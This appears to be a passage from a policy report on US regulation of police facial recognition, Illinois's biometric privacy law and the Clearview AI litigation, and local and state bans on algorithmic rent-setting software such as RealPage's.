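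On July 21, 2022, the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use face recognition to investigate 39 listed crimes (Insurance Journal, 2022). The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) welcomed the vote and reported that the mayor signed the ordinance a week later. The ordinance still barred police from using the software for surveillance. Supporters had also proposed that a judge or magistrate approve each request. According to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022), the council dropped that safeguard two weeks after the first vote because judges wanted to know more about the technology before taking on the job.

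### Virginia's ban goes and comes back

The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorization of use by local law-enforcement agencies* (2021) barred local and campus police from buying or deploying facial recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. The bill had 15 Democratic sponsors and no Republican ones. It took effect in July 2021, and eight months later legislators voted to lift the ban (Insurance Journal, 2022).

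The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) replaced the ban with a list of 14 permitted uses, from identifying a suspect, where police had reasonable suspicion, to identifying a body. The state could approve only software that had found the right person at least 98 percent of the time in federal tests and had performed about equally well across race, skin tone and gender. Police could not use the software to track a person in public in real time or cite a match as grounds for a warrant. An operator who ran a search for a purpose not on the list committed a misdemeanor.

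The Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) called this the country's most stringent law on police use of the technology, and approved of it. A trade group has an obvious reason to prefer strict conditions to a ban, since its members can still sell under them. The reversal had support from both parties, so the Republican takeover of Virginia's House of Delegates between the two laws does not explain it. In the House, 31 Republicans and 23 Democrats voted for the new law, as did 11 Republicans and 16 Democrats in the Senate, including every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus.

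Virginia's permission for police to use facial recognition was temporary. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, as it stood in July 2026, shows that the 2022 rules for campus police expired on July 1 and the 2021 ban replaced them. The same 2022 act set the rules for local police, and the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's training document *2026 Legislative Update* lists the whole act among those expiring that year. Local police are therefore probably under the ban again too. If so, the ban returned because legislators let the 2022 act expire, without a new campaign to restore it.

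Few departments will notice Virginia's rules on facial recognition, because hardly any local force in the state went on to use the tool that the two sides argued over in 2021 and 2022. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department in the state had reported any use in 2023 or 2024, although the law required departments to publish it. The agency then surveyed 199 forces and analyzed 154 responses. Of these, 151 said they had not used facial recognition, and most had never considered it. Lack of money was the other main reason, and only a handful mentioned the burden of the state's rules.

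### Searches that another agency runs

A city's ban on its own use of facial recognition doesn't stop other agencies nearby from using it. According to Biometric Update's summary of a 2024 Washington Post investigation, San Francisco police asked a regional intelligence center and the police in neighboring Daly City to run at least five searches in total. None produced a match.

Austin police made 13 requests for face searches to police in Leander, a nearby suburb, and some led to arrests. Austin officers emailed photos to one Leander officer, who ran them through Clearview AI's face search service and emailed back the results. Clearview's terms forbid customers to share accounts. Austin's rules barred city employees from using face recognition and, with some exceptions, from using information obtained through it. The city said it had not known of the requests and began an investigation.

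The vendor lost a possible contract in Austin because of the ban, but Austin's officers still benefited from the product. Leander was already paying for the service, so the vendor did not gain a new customer in Austin's place.

The counts of five and 13 are minimums, because reporters can count only requests that left a record, and officers can also ask by phone. Prosecutors in many places do not have to tell defendants that a face search identified them, so court files will not reveal all the missing requests. A count of requests also misses searches that another agency runs without being asked. According to EFF, San Francisco police once sent other agencies a bulletin with a suspect's photo, one of those agencies ran a search on its own initiative, and San Francisco police used the result.

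Public reports can miss police use of face recognition even where the law requires them. Virginia's survey asked departments about searches by outside agencies and vendors as well as their own. Three said they had used face recognition, but none had disclosed it in a published report. Two had left it out to protect investigations, which the law allowed, and the third did not know that it had to report. The number of searches in cities with bans is still unknown, as is whether they became rarer after 2024.

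### A private camera network in New Orleans

The most serious case of continued use involves Project NOLA, a private nonprofit that former New Orleans police officer Bryan Lagarde founded and runs. It has about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches, and about 200 of them can recognize faces. According to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025), when the authorities announce that they are looking for someone over a felony, Lagarde or a supervisor enters the person's details. If a camera finds a likely match, Project NOLA sends the match and the location to officers.

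Lagarde says this began in 2022 and that he was open about it from the start. Most residents learned of it from a Washington Post report in May 2025. The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts that April, after the newspaper's questions raised doubts about their legality. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that city law allowed some face recognition but not live recognition by an outside body. At least 34 arrests had followed alerts from the network, and police had told the council about none of them, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*.

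Two council members proposed an ordinance to permit the alerts, but one of them withdrew it in August 2025. Despite the pause, officers were still sending photos to Lagarde in November 2025 so that the system could look for suspects, according to emails cited in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026). Privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained the emails through public records requests. One officer asked for video of a robbery suspect from before the crime, which would mean searching back through recordings of his movements.

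Wollenweber says the department never ordered officers to stop and has released no records from after November, so Stanley's claim that the searches continued into 2026 is an inference. The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaints on the grounds that sending a photo to Project NOLA was not a "use" of face recognition.

Project NOLA also kept sending matches to the state police and federal agencies, which the city's rules do not cover. The police receive the results, but private hosts and donors buy the cameras, which puts much of the system outside public records law.

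### What the wording covers

Bans differ most in whether they cover face recognition run by others. Virginia's 2021 law forbids police to "purchase or deploy" the software and does not mention results from another source. Minneapolis's ordinance also covers agreements with third parties, so the city cannot contract with another body to run the software. Boston bars its officials from asking another agency for a search. Berkeley's ordinance goes further and makes it a violation to request, access or use any information from face recognition, whatever its source. Staff who receive such information by accident must generally destroy it and log the event.

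According to EFF, 12 of the 17 ordinances do not exempt police who use another organization's facial recognition matches in a specific investigation. The other five do, which makes cases like San Francisco's bulletin possible.

A clause on third-party agreements works for formal deals with a regional intelligence center or a vendor. On its own, it would not have covered Project NOLA, which has no contract or formal agreement with New Orleans and worked with individual officers through calls, texts and emails. Wording like Berkeley's would have covered it, because an officer who acts on an alert is using the information.

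Most bans apply only to the city government. Portland, Oregon, passed a second ordinance that bars private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as bars and shops. Few other cities have done the same.

A better-worded ban does not help much if nobody enforces it. Austin's ban covered information from other people's searches, but officers sent 13 requests anyway. EFF recommends a private right of action, and Oakland has a broad one that treats any violation as an injury and lets anyone sue. In New Orleans, Wollenweber's complaints went to the department he was complaining about. In Minneapolis, evidence that police gathered in violation of the ordinance is kept out of court. That is a strong deterrent when a defendant finds out about the search, but the Post's investigation suggests that many never do.

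### The police case and the reply

Police want access because a photo of an unknown suspect is often all they have. Kirkpatrick told a council committee in June 2025 that everybody had seen the benefit of immediate alerts, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. The examples were a terrorist attack on Bourbon Street that January and a jailbreak in May, when face recognition helped police identify one of ten escaped inmates. The jailbreak came a month after the official pause, so it is better evidence for face searches in general than for a standing feed of alerts to city police. A department short of officers has good reason to want what the previous mayor, LaToya Cantrell, called a "force multiplying tool" in the City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022).

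The ACLU of Louisiana replied in 2022 that both the police and the sponsors of the repeal had admitted there was no evidence that it would reduce violence. Opponents also point to errors. Biometric Update reports that at least seven Americans have been wrongfully arrested after face searches, six of them Black. Agaro describes Randal Reid, a Georgia man who spent nearly a week in jail over a crime in Louisiana, where he had never been. Federal tests of face recognition software found more false matches for Asian and African American faces, with the highest rates for African American women.

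Neither side has the data to settle whether the searches are worth the risk. The 34 arrests in New Orleans are reported without the number of false alerts, or of arrests that police would have made anyway. The seven wrongful arrests are reported without the total number of searches, and the public usually doesn't learn that a search pointed to the wrong person unless police make an arrest.

The dispute in New Orleans is now more about control than accuracy. The police department's draft policy would limit access to trained investigators and to outside bodies with a written agreement, require a second examiner to check possible matches, and log every request, including those to private networks. It would also ban searches made only to establish someone's immigration status. The ACLU calls exemptions of this kind "paper thin". Agaro objects that police broke the looser rules of 2022, which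 gives little reason to trust them with wider powers.

Kirkpatrick has proposed that the city build its own camera network. A public network would at least be subject to records requests and council oversight, which largely do not apply to Project NOLA. Lagarde does not want police to run their own searches on his system. He says the people who host the cameras provide the oversight, since they can switch them off.

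## Illinois's biometric privacy law and Clearview AI

The city bans restrict police use of face recognition. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) restricts private companies and lets people sue the companies that collect their data. Legislators in more than a dozen states have tried to copy the act, but none of those states has passed a law on the same model.

### What the act requires

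The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. Under its 2017 text, a company must tell a person in writing that it is collecting such data, for what purpose and for how long, and then get a signed release. According to *Biometric Data in Focus* (2026), a guide for businesses from the law firm Venable, companies must also follow a deletion policy and may not sell the data. The act exempts contractors working for state and local government, and Clearview AI later built its business on that exemption.

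A person who wins a lawsuit can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or actual losses if those are higher, plus lawyers' fees. The fixed sums matter because few people could put a dollar amount on the harm from one face scan.

The act posed little risk to companies for its first decade. Miller (2021), in *Targeted biometric privacy proposals fail in US state legislatures*, attributes the increase in risk to a 2019 ruling in which the Illinois Supreme Court let people sue over a violation without showing any further injury. By the end of 2021, plaintiffs had filed more than 850 class actions in Illinois.

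### How the damages add up

Many of the suits concerned time clocks that read workers' fingerprints. In a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the Illinois Supreme Court in 2023 treated every scan as a separate violation. Constangy's *After 16 years, BIPA is amended to limit potential damages for violations* reports that White Castle had warned of "annihilative" damages, and that the court left it to legislators to reduce them.

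Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in August 2024. According to Workplace Privacy Report's *Illinois Governor Signs BIPA Amendment Into Law* (2024), a company that repeatedly collects the same kind of biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, and the person can recover damages once.

Suppose a bakery has 20 employees who clock in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year, and it never asked for their consent. Each employee makes 500 scans a year, for a total of 10,000.

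| | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in one year | 20 × 500 = 10,000 | 20 |
| If negligent | 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million | 20 × $1,000 = $20,000 |
| If reckless or intentional | 10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million | 20 × $5,000 = $100,000 |

Kilpatrick's *Illinois legislature passes bill amending BIPA violation accrual standards* puts White Castle's likely exposure under the new rule at $10 million to $50 million, which implies roughly 10,000 workers. If each worker made only one scan per working day, a year of negligent violations would have come to about $2.5 billion under the old rule.

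In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied the limit to cases already pending when the amendment passed, as Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision* explains. Illinois courts decide what Illinois law means and could still disagree.

The amendment helps employers that scan a small staff many times far more than it helps a company that scans millions of people once each. The class-action lawyers valued Clearview at about $225 million in January 2024. With or without the amendment, damages for negligent violations against only 225,000 Illinois residents would have equaled the company's entire value.

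### Why the right to sue did not spread

Texas passed a biometric law in 2009 and Washington passed one in 2017. Both require consent, but only the state attorney general can enforce them. The wave of Illinois suits came later, so neither legislature can have been reacting to it. General business opposition to private lawsuits is a likelier reason for limiting enforcement to the attorney general, and the evidence for it is much better in Washington than in Texas.

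According to MultiState, which tracks state legislation, Washington's House speaker refused in 2021 to consider a broader privacy bill without a private right of action. A compromise would have let people sue for a court order but not for money. It satisfied neither businesses nor groups like the ACLU, and the bill died. Another bill failed in 2025, and Corporate Compliance Insights' *What Stalled State Data Privacy Laws 2025* says businesses opposed it mainly because it would have let consumers sue.

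Miller lists nine states where attempts to copy Illinois's biometric privacy law died in 2021: California, Colorado, Kentucky, Maryland, South Carolina, Texas, Vermont, Washington and West Virginia. Industry lobbyists fought the bills, and the right to sue was a main point of dispute. Opponents called Illinois a "Wild West" of lawsuits that mostly enriched lawyers. Supporters replied that their constituents deserved the same remedy as people in Illinois. Legislators apparently learned from Illinois, as Shipan and Volden's account of diffusion would predict, but many saw its experience as a reason to be wary of similar laws.

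New York has come closest. Privacy Daily's *NY Biometric Privacy Bills Advance; Age-Verification Legislation Fails* (2025) reports that the state Senate passed a version 43 to 18 in 2024, and that the Assembly's bill did not advance. The Senate passed another in June 2026, and LegiScan's *NY S01422* records that it also died in the Assembly. Party loyalty is a poor explanation for these failures, since the Assembly's version had both Republican and Democratic sponsors.

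The consent rule spread much further than the right to sue. Venable reports that Colorado added biometric consent rules to its privacy law in 2024, some of them stricter than Illinois's. In May 2026 Louisiana became the twenty-second state with a comprehensive privacy law, and its law also requires consent for biometric data. As of 2025, California's was the only comprehensive state privacy law that gave consumers a right to sue, and that right was limited.

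Illinois has kept the act's right to sue despite repeated efforts to weaken it. In 2021 conservative legislators introduced more than a dozen bills to narrow or repeal the act, and all failed. BCLP's *US biometric laws and pending legislation tracker* lists bills from 2025 that would exempt time clocks and any scan that software converts into numbers. The second exemption would cover most modern face recognition, which compares faces as strings of numbers.

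### Clearview leaves Illinois

Clearview, a company based in New York, copies photos from public websites and social media and computes a numerical description of each face, called a "facial vector". A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other photos of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. Its early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage.

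People began to sue soon after the *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020. That May, Clearview said in court papers that it was closing all its accounts in Illinois and all non-government accounts elsewhere. It then argued that Illinois courts had no jurisdiction over it, according to *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, an entry in DAIL, a George Washington University database of AI lawsuits. Clearview had stopped selling in the restricted state and was trying to use its departure as a legal defense.

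The ACLU and five other groups sued in an Illinois court on May 28, 2020, and the judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2021. Clearview could not settle the dispute by leaving the Illinois market, because the plaintiffs objected to its collection of Illinois residents' faces, which did not depend on having customers there.

Clearview also argued that it had a free speech right to analyze public photos, and that Illinois could not regulate conduct outside the state. Inside Privacy's *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI* reports that a federal judge rejected both arguments at an early stage in a separate set of class actions. Neither case reached a trial.

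### The 2022 settlement

Clearview and the ACLU's side signed a settlement on May 4, 2022, and the Illinois court put the settlement's main terms into an order on May 11. Clearview admitted no wrongdoing. The terms below come from the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) and the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*.

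| Term | Where | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| No access for private companies or individuals, unless the sale is exempt from the Illinois act or follows its consent rules | Nationwide | Permanent, unless a new law would allow the access |
| No access for government employees acting outside their official duties | Nationwide | Same as above |
| Clearview must delete facial vectors from before it stopped serving private customers | Whole database | Due 14 days after its duty to preserve evidence in other lawsuits ends |
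| No access for Illinois state and local agencies, including police, or their contractors | Illinois | May 11, 2027 |
| No access for private companies in Illinois, even where the act would permit it | Illinois | May 11, 2027 |
| Clearview must filter out photos whose location data place them in Illinois | Illinois | May 11, 2027 |
| Residents can submit a photo to have themselves blocked from search results | Illinois | No end date, but a change in the law can modify it |

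The agreement still allows Clearview to serve federal agencies, including their offices in Illinois, and state and local governments outside Illinois. The plaintiffs acknowledged that Clearview would recreate the facial vectors, or already had, while working as a government contractor exempt from the act, which weakens the requirement to delete them.

Unless legislators act, Clearview can sell to Illinois police again from May 2027, when the part of the settlement that most resembles a city ban on police use expires. The groups that sued promised not to bring new claims over the business practices in their complaint. They can ask the court to lift that promise for sales to Illinois agencies only if a new law restricts those sales.

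### The class actions

The ACLU's settlement paid nothing to the people in the database, and the class actions sought money that Clearview did not have. Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years* quotes a court memo saying that investment and government contracts "had dried up during the litigation". The lawyers therefore negotiated a payment equivalent to a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the January 2024 valuation. Each class member from Illinois would get ten shares of the fund, each member from California, New York or Virginia would get five, and all other members would get one.

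A district judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit threw it out on July 13, 2026, and sent the case back to the lower court. Judge Hamilton (2026) wrote in *In re Clearview AI* that no one had represented the people who would get a single share when the lawyers divided the money. The court did not object in principle to paying in equity, or to a deal that placed no new limits on Clearview's business.

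### Clearview's business in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Clearview had $16 million in annual recurring revenue and was not yet profitable, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs*. It had many local police customers but had struggled to win federal ones. Hal Lambert, one of its new co-chief executives and a fundraiser for President Trump, set out to win more federal customers.

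Federal agencies have bought more since then. US Customs and Border Protection placed two orders in June 2025, for $30,000 and $15,000. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* reports that the agency agreed in February 2026 to pay $225,000 for 15 one-year licenses. ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026) mentions a $9.2 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). That is more than half of Clearview's annual revenue as of early 2025, although the contract may cover more than one year.

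Other federal agencies are small customers. Army special forces renewed five licenses in February 2026. Kimery (2026) found in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using the service months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases. *Clearview AI*, Biometric Update's page of collected coverage, also reports that the FBI uses the service and that Dallas police plan to extend searches to minor crimes such as package theft.

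Clearview also advertised more images, with more than 60 billion in February 2026 and more than 70 billion by September, up from about 30 billion when Lambert took over. The contracts show a wider federal customer base, but Clearview's 2026 revenue is not public, so it is unclear how fast the company as a whole has grown.

Little of this looks like relocation. Clearview's federal growth came three years after the settlement and followed changes in the U.S. presidency and the company's management. Its move from private buyers to government agencies is closer to a change of customer, since it sold the same product to buyers the Illinois act does not cover.

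### Can one state set terms for the country?

When the ACLU announced the settlement, its lawyer Nathan Freed Wessler said that Clearview would have to follow Illinois law "not just in the state, but across the country". This is largely true for private buyers. Clearview cannot sell ordinary access to a store in Ohio, for example, even though Ohio never passed such a law.

But Clearview agreed to that term, and no court ruled that Illinois could impose it. In the class actions, Hamilton wrote that the Illinois act could not support a nationwide order, because only the Illinois residents had brought claims under it. Only the parties can enforce the settlement, and it binds only Clearview, so a rival face search company could sell to the same Ohio store unless someone sued it too.

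Clearview extended its other Illinois concessions state by state rather than to everyone. According to Hamilton, it offered opt-outs in other states, or stopped doing business there, when a new biometric privacy law made this necessary. It did so in California and Virginia but not in New York, which had no such law.

Several larger companies have also withheld products from Illinois. In 2018 Google launched a feature that matched selfies to museum portraits, but not in Illinois or Texas. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognizes its owners' faces, in Illinois. Meta turned off some face filters in Illinois and Texas in 2022, while denying that they used face recognition. When Amazon's Ring launched a doorbell feature that identifies familiar visitors in late 2025, it excluded Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon, whose face recognition ban also covers private businesses. Some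 makers of therapy apps later left Illinois over a different law.

Texas is on these lists even though only its attorney general can sue companies under its biometric law. This suggests that companies will also withhold a product where they expect the attorney general to sue. Venable notes that Texas has enforced the law actively.

Facebook is the best example of an Illinois law affecting users everywhere. In 2020 it agreed to pay $650 million to settle claims under the act, and in 2021 it shut down its face recognition system for all users. Miller presents the shutdown as a result of the litigation, but Facebook was also under pressure from regulators and critics elsewhere, so the litigation was probably only part of the reason.

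Companies can more easily limit their compliance to one state when they know where their users are. An app can check a phone's location, and a manufacturer can refuse to ship to an Illinois address, but Clearview usually cannot tell where the person in a scraped photo lives. Its filter catches only images with Illinois location data, so a Chicago resident's vacation photos from Florida would stay in the database unless that person opted out.

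## City and state bans on rent-setting software

By August 2026, at least 14 American cities and counties had restricted software that recommends rents to landlords, starting with San Francisco in 2024. New York and California had also passed state laws. City bans on police face recognition spread at about the same pace, but most of them apply only to city staff, while the rent-software rules apply to private landlords and often their vendors. Most of the rent-software rules also let tenants sue. A similar right to sue in Illinois's biometric law kept other states from copying it.

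### How the software arrives at a rent

Large landlords use revenue-management software to decide what to charge for each vacant apartment and each lease renewal. The best-known vendor is RealPage, a company in Richardson, Texas. Yardi sells a competing product.

*DOJ Settles Its Algorithmic Price-Fixing Case Against RealPage* (2025), by Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that represents a defendant in related cases, summarizes the complaint that the US Justice Department filed against RealPage in August 2024. According to the complaint, competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their rents and other lease terms. RealPage used this pooled data both to train its pricing model and to calculate each recommendation, so the rent it recommended to one landlord depended partly on competitors' private figures.

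A hypothetical example shows why private rental data is useful to landlords. Two apartment buildings face each other, and both advertise one-bedroom apartments at $2,000. The first building's owner can see that advertised price, but not that the second building is 98 percent full and its tenants are renewing at $2,150. Knowing this, the owner could raise rents with little fear of losing tenants to the building across the street. If both owners use the same software, it can recommend that both raise rents.

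Antitrust law allows a landlord to match a rival's public prices, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, forbids competitors to agree on prices. Plaintiffs argue that landlords did this through RealPage's rent-setting software without speaking to each other. Renters first made the argument in a class action in October 2022. The Justice Department and eight state attorneys general added a claim that RealPage used its large store of data to monopolize the market for this software.

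RealPage says its recommendations are only advice. Arizona's attorney general disputes this in a lawsuit, according to Open Markets Institute's *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated Its Free Speech*. The attorney general estimates that landlords follow the recommendations more than 90 percent of the time, and alleges that RealPage encouraged them to accept prices automatically, employed "pricing advisors" to keep them following the recommendations, and could drop those who departed from them too often. No court has tested these allegations at trial. The institute campaigns against corporate concentration.

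Judges have disagreed about how to treat pricing software. Arnold & Porter's *Algorithmic Pricing Bans Go Coast to Coast* (2025) lists three outcomes. A federal appeals court found no antitrust violation in a case against the software company Cendyn. The Tennessee court handling the renters' suits against RealPage applied the "rule of reason", which requires plaintiffs to prove that a practice did more harm than good. A judge in Washington State, in a case against Yardi, treated it as automatically illegal for landlords to agree to hand over confidential data and charge the recommended prices.

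Under a city ban, tenants have to prove only that a landlord used the forbidden kind of software, not that landlords agreed to anything. Berkeley's council wrote in its ordinance that it was acting "instead of waiting for court processes which may take years to resolve".

### From San Francisco to Albany and Sacramento

San Francisco's ban took effect in October 2024, less than two months after the Justice Department sued. Philadelphia's council acted the same month. Berkeley followed in March 2025 and Minneapolis in April, then Jersey City, Providence and San Diego in May, and Hoboken and Seattle in July.

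Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide for landlords, adds King County and Spokane in Washington, Portland in Oregon, Santa Ana in California and Rockville in Maryland. Rockville's ban takes effect in January 2027. The firm's list of 14 omits at least one ban, dated June 24, 2025, which appears on eCode360 (2025), a site that publishes city codes. The ban's numbering matches Santa Monica's, and it lets a tenant facing eviction use the landlord's violation as a defense.

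The federal suit partly explains why so many councils acted within two years, since it gave them all the same accusation at the same time. But councils also copied one another. Nine of the 14 places on Morgan Lewis' list are in California, Washington or New Jersey. Seattle and Spokane both ban "coordinating services", a term the firm doesn't use for any ordinance outside Washington. Berkeley's ordinance and what is probably Santa Monica's both count violations by the month and by the apartment, in a sentence that ends with "shall constitute a separate and distinct violation".

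Advocates also shaped the wording. San Francisco's ban covers "algorithmic devices", and Berkeley's first draft used the same phrase. TechEquity (2025), an advocacy group, wrote to Berkeley that "device" suggests hardware, which might let software companies claim the ban did not apply to them. In a supplement to the draft, the City of Berkeley (2025) replaced the phrase with "pricing algorithms".

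Colorado's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the state's general AI law a year earlier, vetoed it in May. Colorado's attorney general was then suing RealPage alongside the Justice Department, so the veto probably doesn't mean that the state's officials thought the software harmless. Proposals in Montgomery County, Maryland; Evanston, Illinois; and Rhode Island were still pending in August 2026.

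California and New York both acted in October 2025, but their laws differ greatly. California's covers every industry and any "common pricing algorithm" that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data, public or not. Using one is illegal only as part of a conspiracy or when someone coerces another party into adopting the recommended price. Arnold & Porter concludes that the law changes little for a company that avoids coercion, because conspiracies were already illegal. The larger changes may be to antitrust cases in general. The new law makes it easier for complaints to survive an early motion to dismiss, and a companion law raised the maximum corporate fine from $1 million to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is higher.

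New York's law covers only housing, but it applies even without conspiracy or coercion. A landlord may not set rents based on recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". That means collecting prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more owners or managers, analyzing them, and recommending rents or other terms. The definition includes historical data and training an algorithm, and does not appear to exempt public data. Companies face fines of up to $1 million, and individuals face fines of up to $100,000 and up to four years in prison.

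### What the ordinances cover

The table compares some of the local rules, using Morgan Lewis' descriptions for all but Berkeley.

| Place | Data or software covered | Who may sue | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Software that uses competitors' nonpublic data | Tenants | $1,000 per apartment per month |
| Berkeley (final version) | Software that uses competitors' nonpublic data less than 90 days old | Tenants, city attorney | $1,000 per apartment per month |
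| Philadelphia | Rent-setting algorithms | Anyone harmed | $2,000 per violation, or triple the actual damages |
| Jersey City | Algorithmic services that coordinate rents | Tenants, city | $2,000 per day |
| Providence | Rent-setting algorithms | City solicitor | $500 per day per violation |
| Spokane | Purchase of "coordinating services" | City | $5,000 per violation |
| Portland, Oregon | Algorithm-assisted coordination of rents | Tenants, if the owner has 16 or more units | Triple damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

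How a city counts violations can matter more than the fine for each one. A Berkeley landlord who used banned software for six months to set rents on 100 apartments would commit 600 violations, because each apartment counts separately each month. At $1,000 per violation, the maximum penalty would be $600,000. If Providence treated the same conduct as one continuing violation, 183 days at $500 a day would come to $91,500.

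Berkeley's ordinance exposes vendors to less liability than landlords. Tenants can sue only a landlord who used the software, and the rule that multiplies violations by apartments and months applies only to landlords. The city attorney can sue a company that sells the software and seek up to $1,000 per violation, plus damages and lawyers' fees. The ordinance therefore works mainly by making RealPage's customers worry about liability.

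### RealPage against Berkeley

Berkeley's council first approved its ban on March 11, 2025, by 8 votes to 1, and gave final approval two weeks later. RealPage sued in federal court in early April. It argued that the ordinance violated its First Amendment right to free speech by prohibiting it from giving landlords advice.

Berkeley promised not to enforce the ban against RealPage while the court considered the company's request to block it, and later extended the promise to landlords. In June, city attorney Brown told the council that the case had already imposed "significant costs" and that RealPage would agree to extend the court deadlines again only if the city amended, repealed or suspended the ordinance (Brown, 2025, *Amendments to Ordinance Prohibiting the Sale or Use of Coordinated Pricing Algorithms*). The council unanimously suspended the ordinance until March 2026.

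In November, Brown returned with amendments from talks with RealPage and said the city expected them to end the case. The council passed them without a dissenting vote. The new ordinance took effect in January 2026, and on January 14 RealPage dismissed its suit with prejudice, meaning it cannot bring the same claims again. No judge decided whether Berkeley's ban violated the First Amendment.

Berkeley's *Ordinance No. 7,974-N.S* has the text from before the talks, and *Ordinance No. 7,992-N.S* has the final text, with a much narrower definition.

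| | June 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor data | Information on rents, occupancy, lease dates and the like, with no exception for public data | Only information that the general public cannot get, that concerns other landlords' properties and is less than 90 days old |
| What the software does with it | Recommends or predicts prices | Calculates and recommends rents, fees, occupancy or other lease terms |
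| Training a model on competitors' data | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Reports of anonymous, combined data | Exempt if a trade association publishes them | Exempt whoever publishes them, if they don't recommend rents or other terms |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000 per apartment per month | $1,000 per apartment per month |

The city stated in the old text's introductory findings that it did not mean to stop software from using public data, but the text's definition of competitor data did not exclude public data. The amendment resolved this contradiction in RealPage's favor. The 90-day limit and the exemption for training went further by permitting some uses of confidential data that the city had condemned in the original findings.

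The council also deleted most of its accusations. The June text said the programs let landlords "artificially inflate" rents and had contributed to evictions. The November text says the programs "reportedly" let landlords coordinate "to impact rents and vacancy rates". Berkeley kept its penalties and the tenants' right to sue, but RealPage got the changes that mattered most to its product.

### Did the suit scare off other cities?

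RealPage's lawsuit led Berkeley to suspend its ordinance within three months, but the dates don't suggest that it deterred other councils. Of the 14 places on Morgan Lewis' list, only San Francisco, Philadelphia and Berkeley had clearly acted before RealPage sued, and Minneapolis acted in the same month. Jersey City, Providence, San Diego, Hoboken and Seattle all acted between May and July 2025, while the Berkeley case was still in court.

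The other five places probably acted later too. Their bans took effect or will take effect between October 2025 and January 2027, and Arnold & Porter's list from late October 2025 included none of them. That makes about ten local bans after the suit, not counting the one that is probably Santa Monica's or the two state laws. The suit may still have deterred some councils, and proposals dropped quietly would leave little record. But it didn't stop the spread, and New York passed a broader law than Berkeley's while the case was pending.

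RealPage's choice of targets may explain why. Morgan Lewis lists a RealPage challenge to only one local ban, Berkeley's. Berkeley's original definition covered public data, as New York's law appears to. The bans in San Francisco and Minneapolis cover only nonpublic data, which the Justice Department was pressing RealPage to give up anyway. If the company was mainly fighting for the right to use public data, a council could avoid a lawsuit by limiting its ban to nonpublic data.

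### The case against New York

RealPage sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, in November 2025, a month before the state's law took effect. Its chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, said the law "denies housing providers access to lawful analysis and information", in a statement REI INK published as *RealPage Sues to Stop Unconstitutional New York Law Banning Lawful Speech*.

Much of a First Amendment case depends on how strictly the court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, which usually applies when a law restricts speech because of its content, the government must show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail. Restrictions on commercial speech, such as advertising, get intermediate scrutiny, which requires a reasonable fit between the law and its goal. A law that only requires a business to disclose plain facts can face an even easier test,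 called *Zauderer* review after a 1985 Supreme Court case.

RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) argues that New York's law restricts speech and fails strict scrutiny. May's *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says* (2026) reports that Attorney General James replied in January 2026 that the company was trying to weaken antitrust enforcement and loosen long-standing limits on commercial speech. She is concerned that a cartel could defend its price list as speech if price recommendations get the same protection as political opinions. RealPage's best answer is that the law applies even without a cartel, including when a landlord uses the software alone and the software draws only on old or public figures.

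In April 2026, RealPage told the court hearing its challenge to a New York law that a new Supreme Court decision had clarified which legal test should apply (Dixon, 2026, *RealPage Flags Justices' Therapy Ruling In NY Law Challenge*). The justices had ruled against Colorado's ban on conversion therapy in a case about what licensed counselors may say to their clients.

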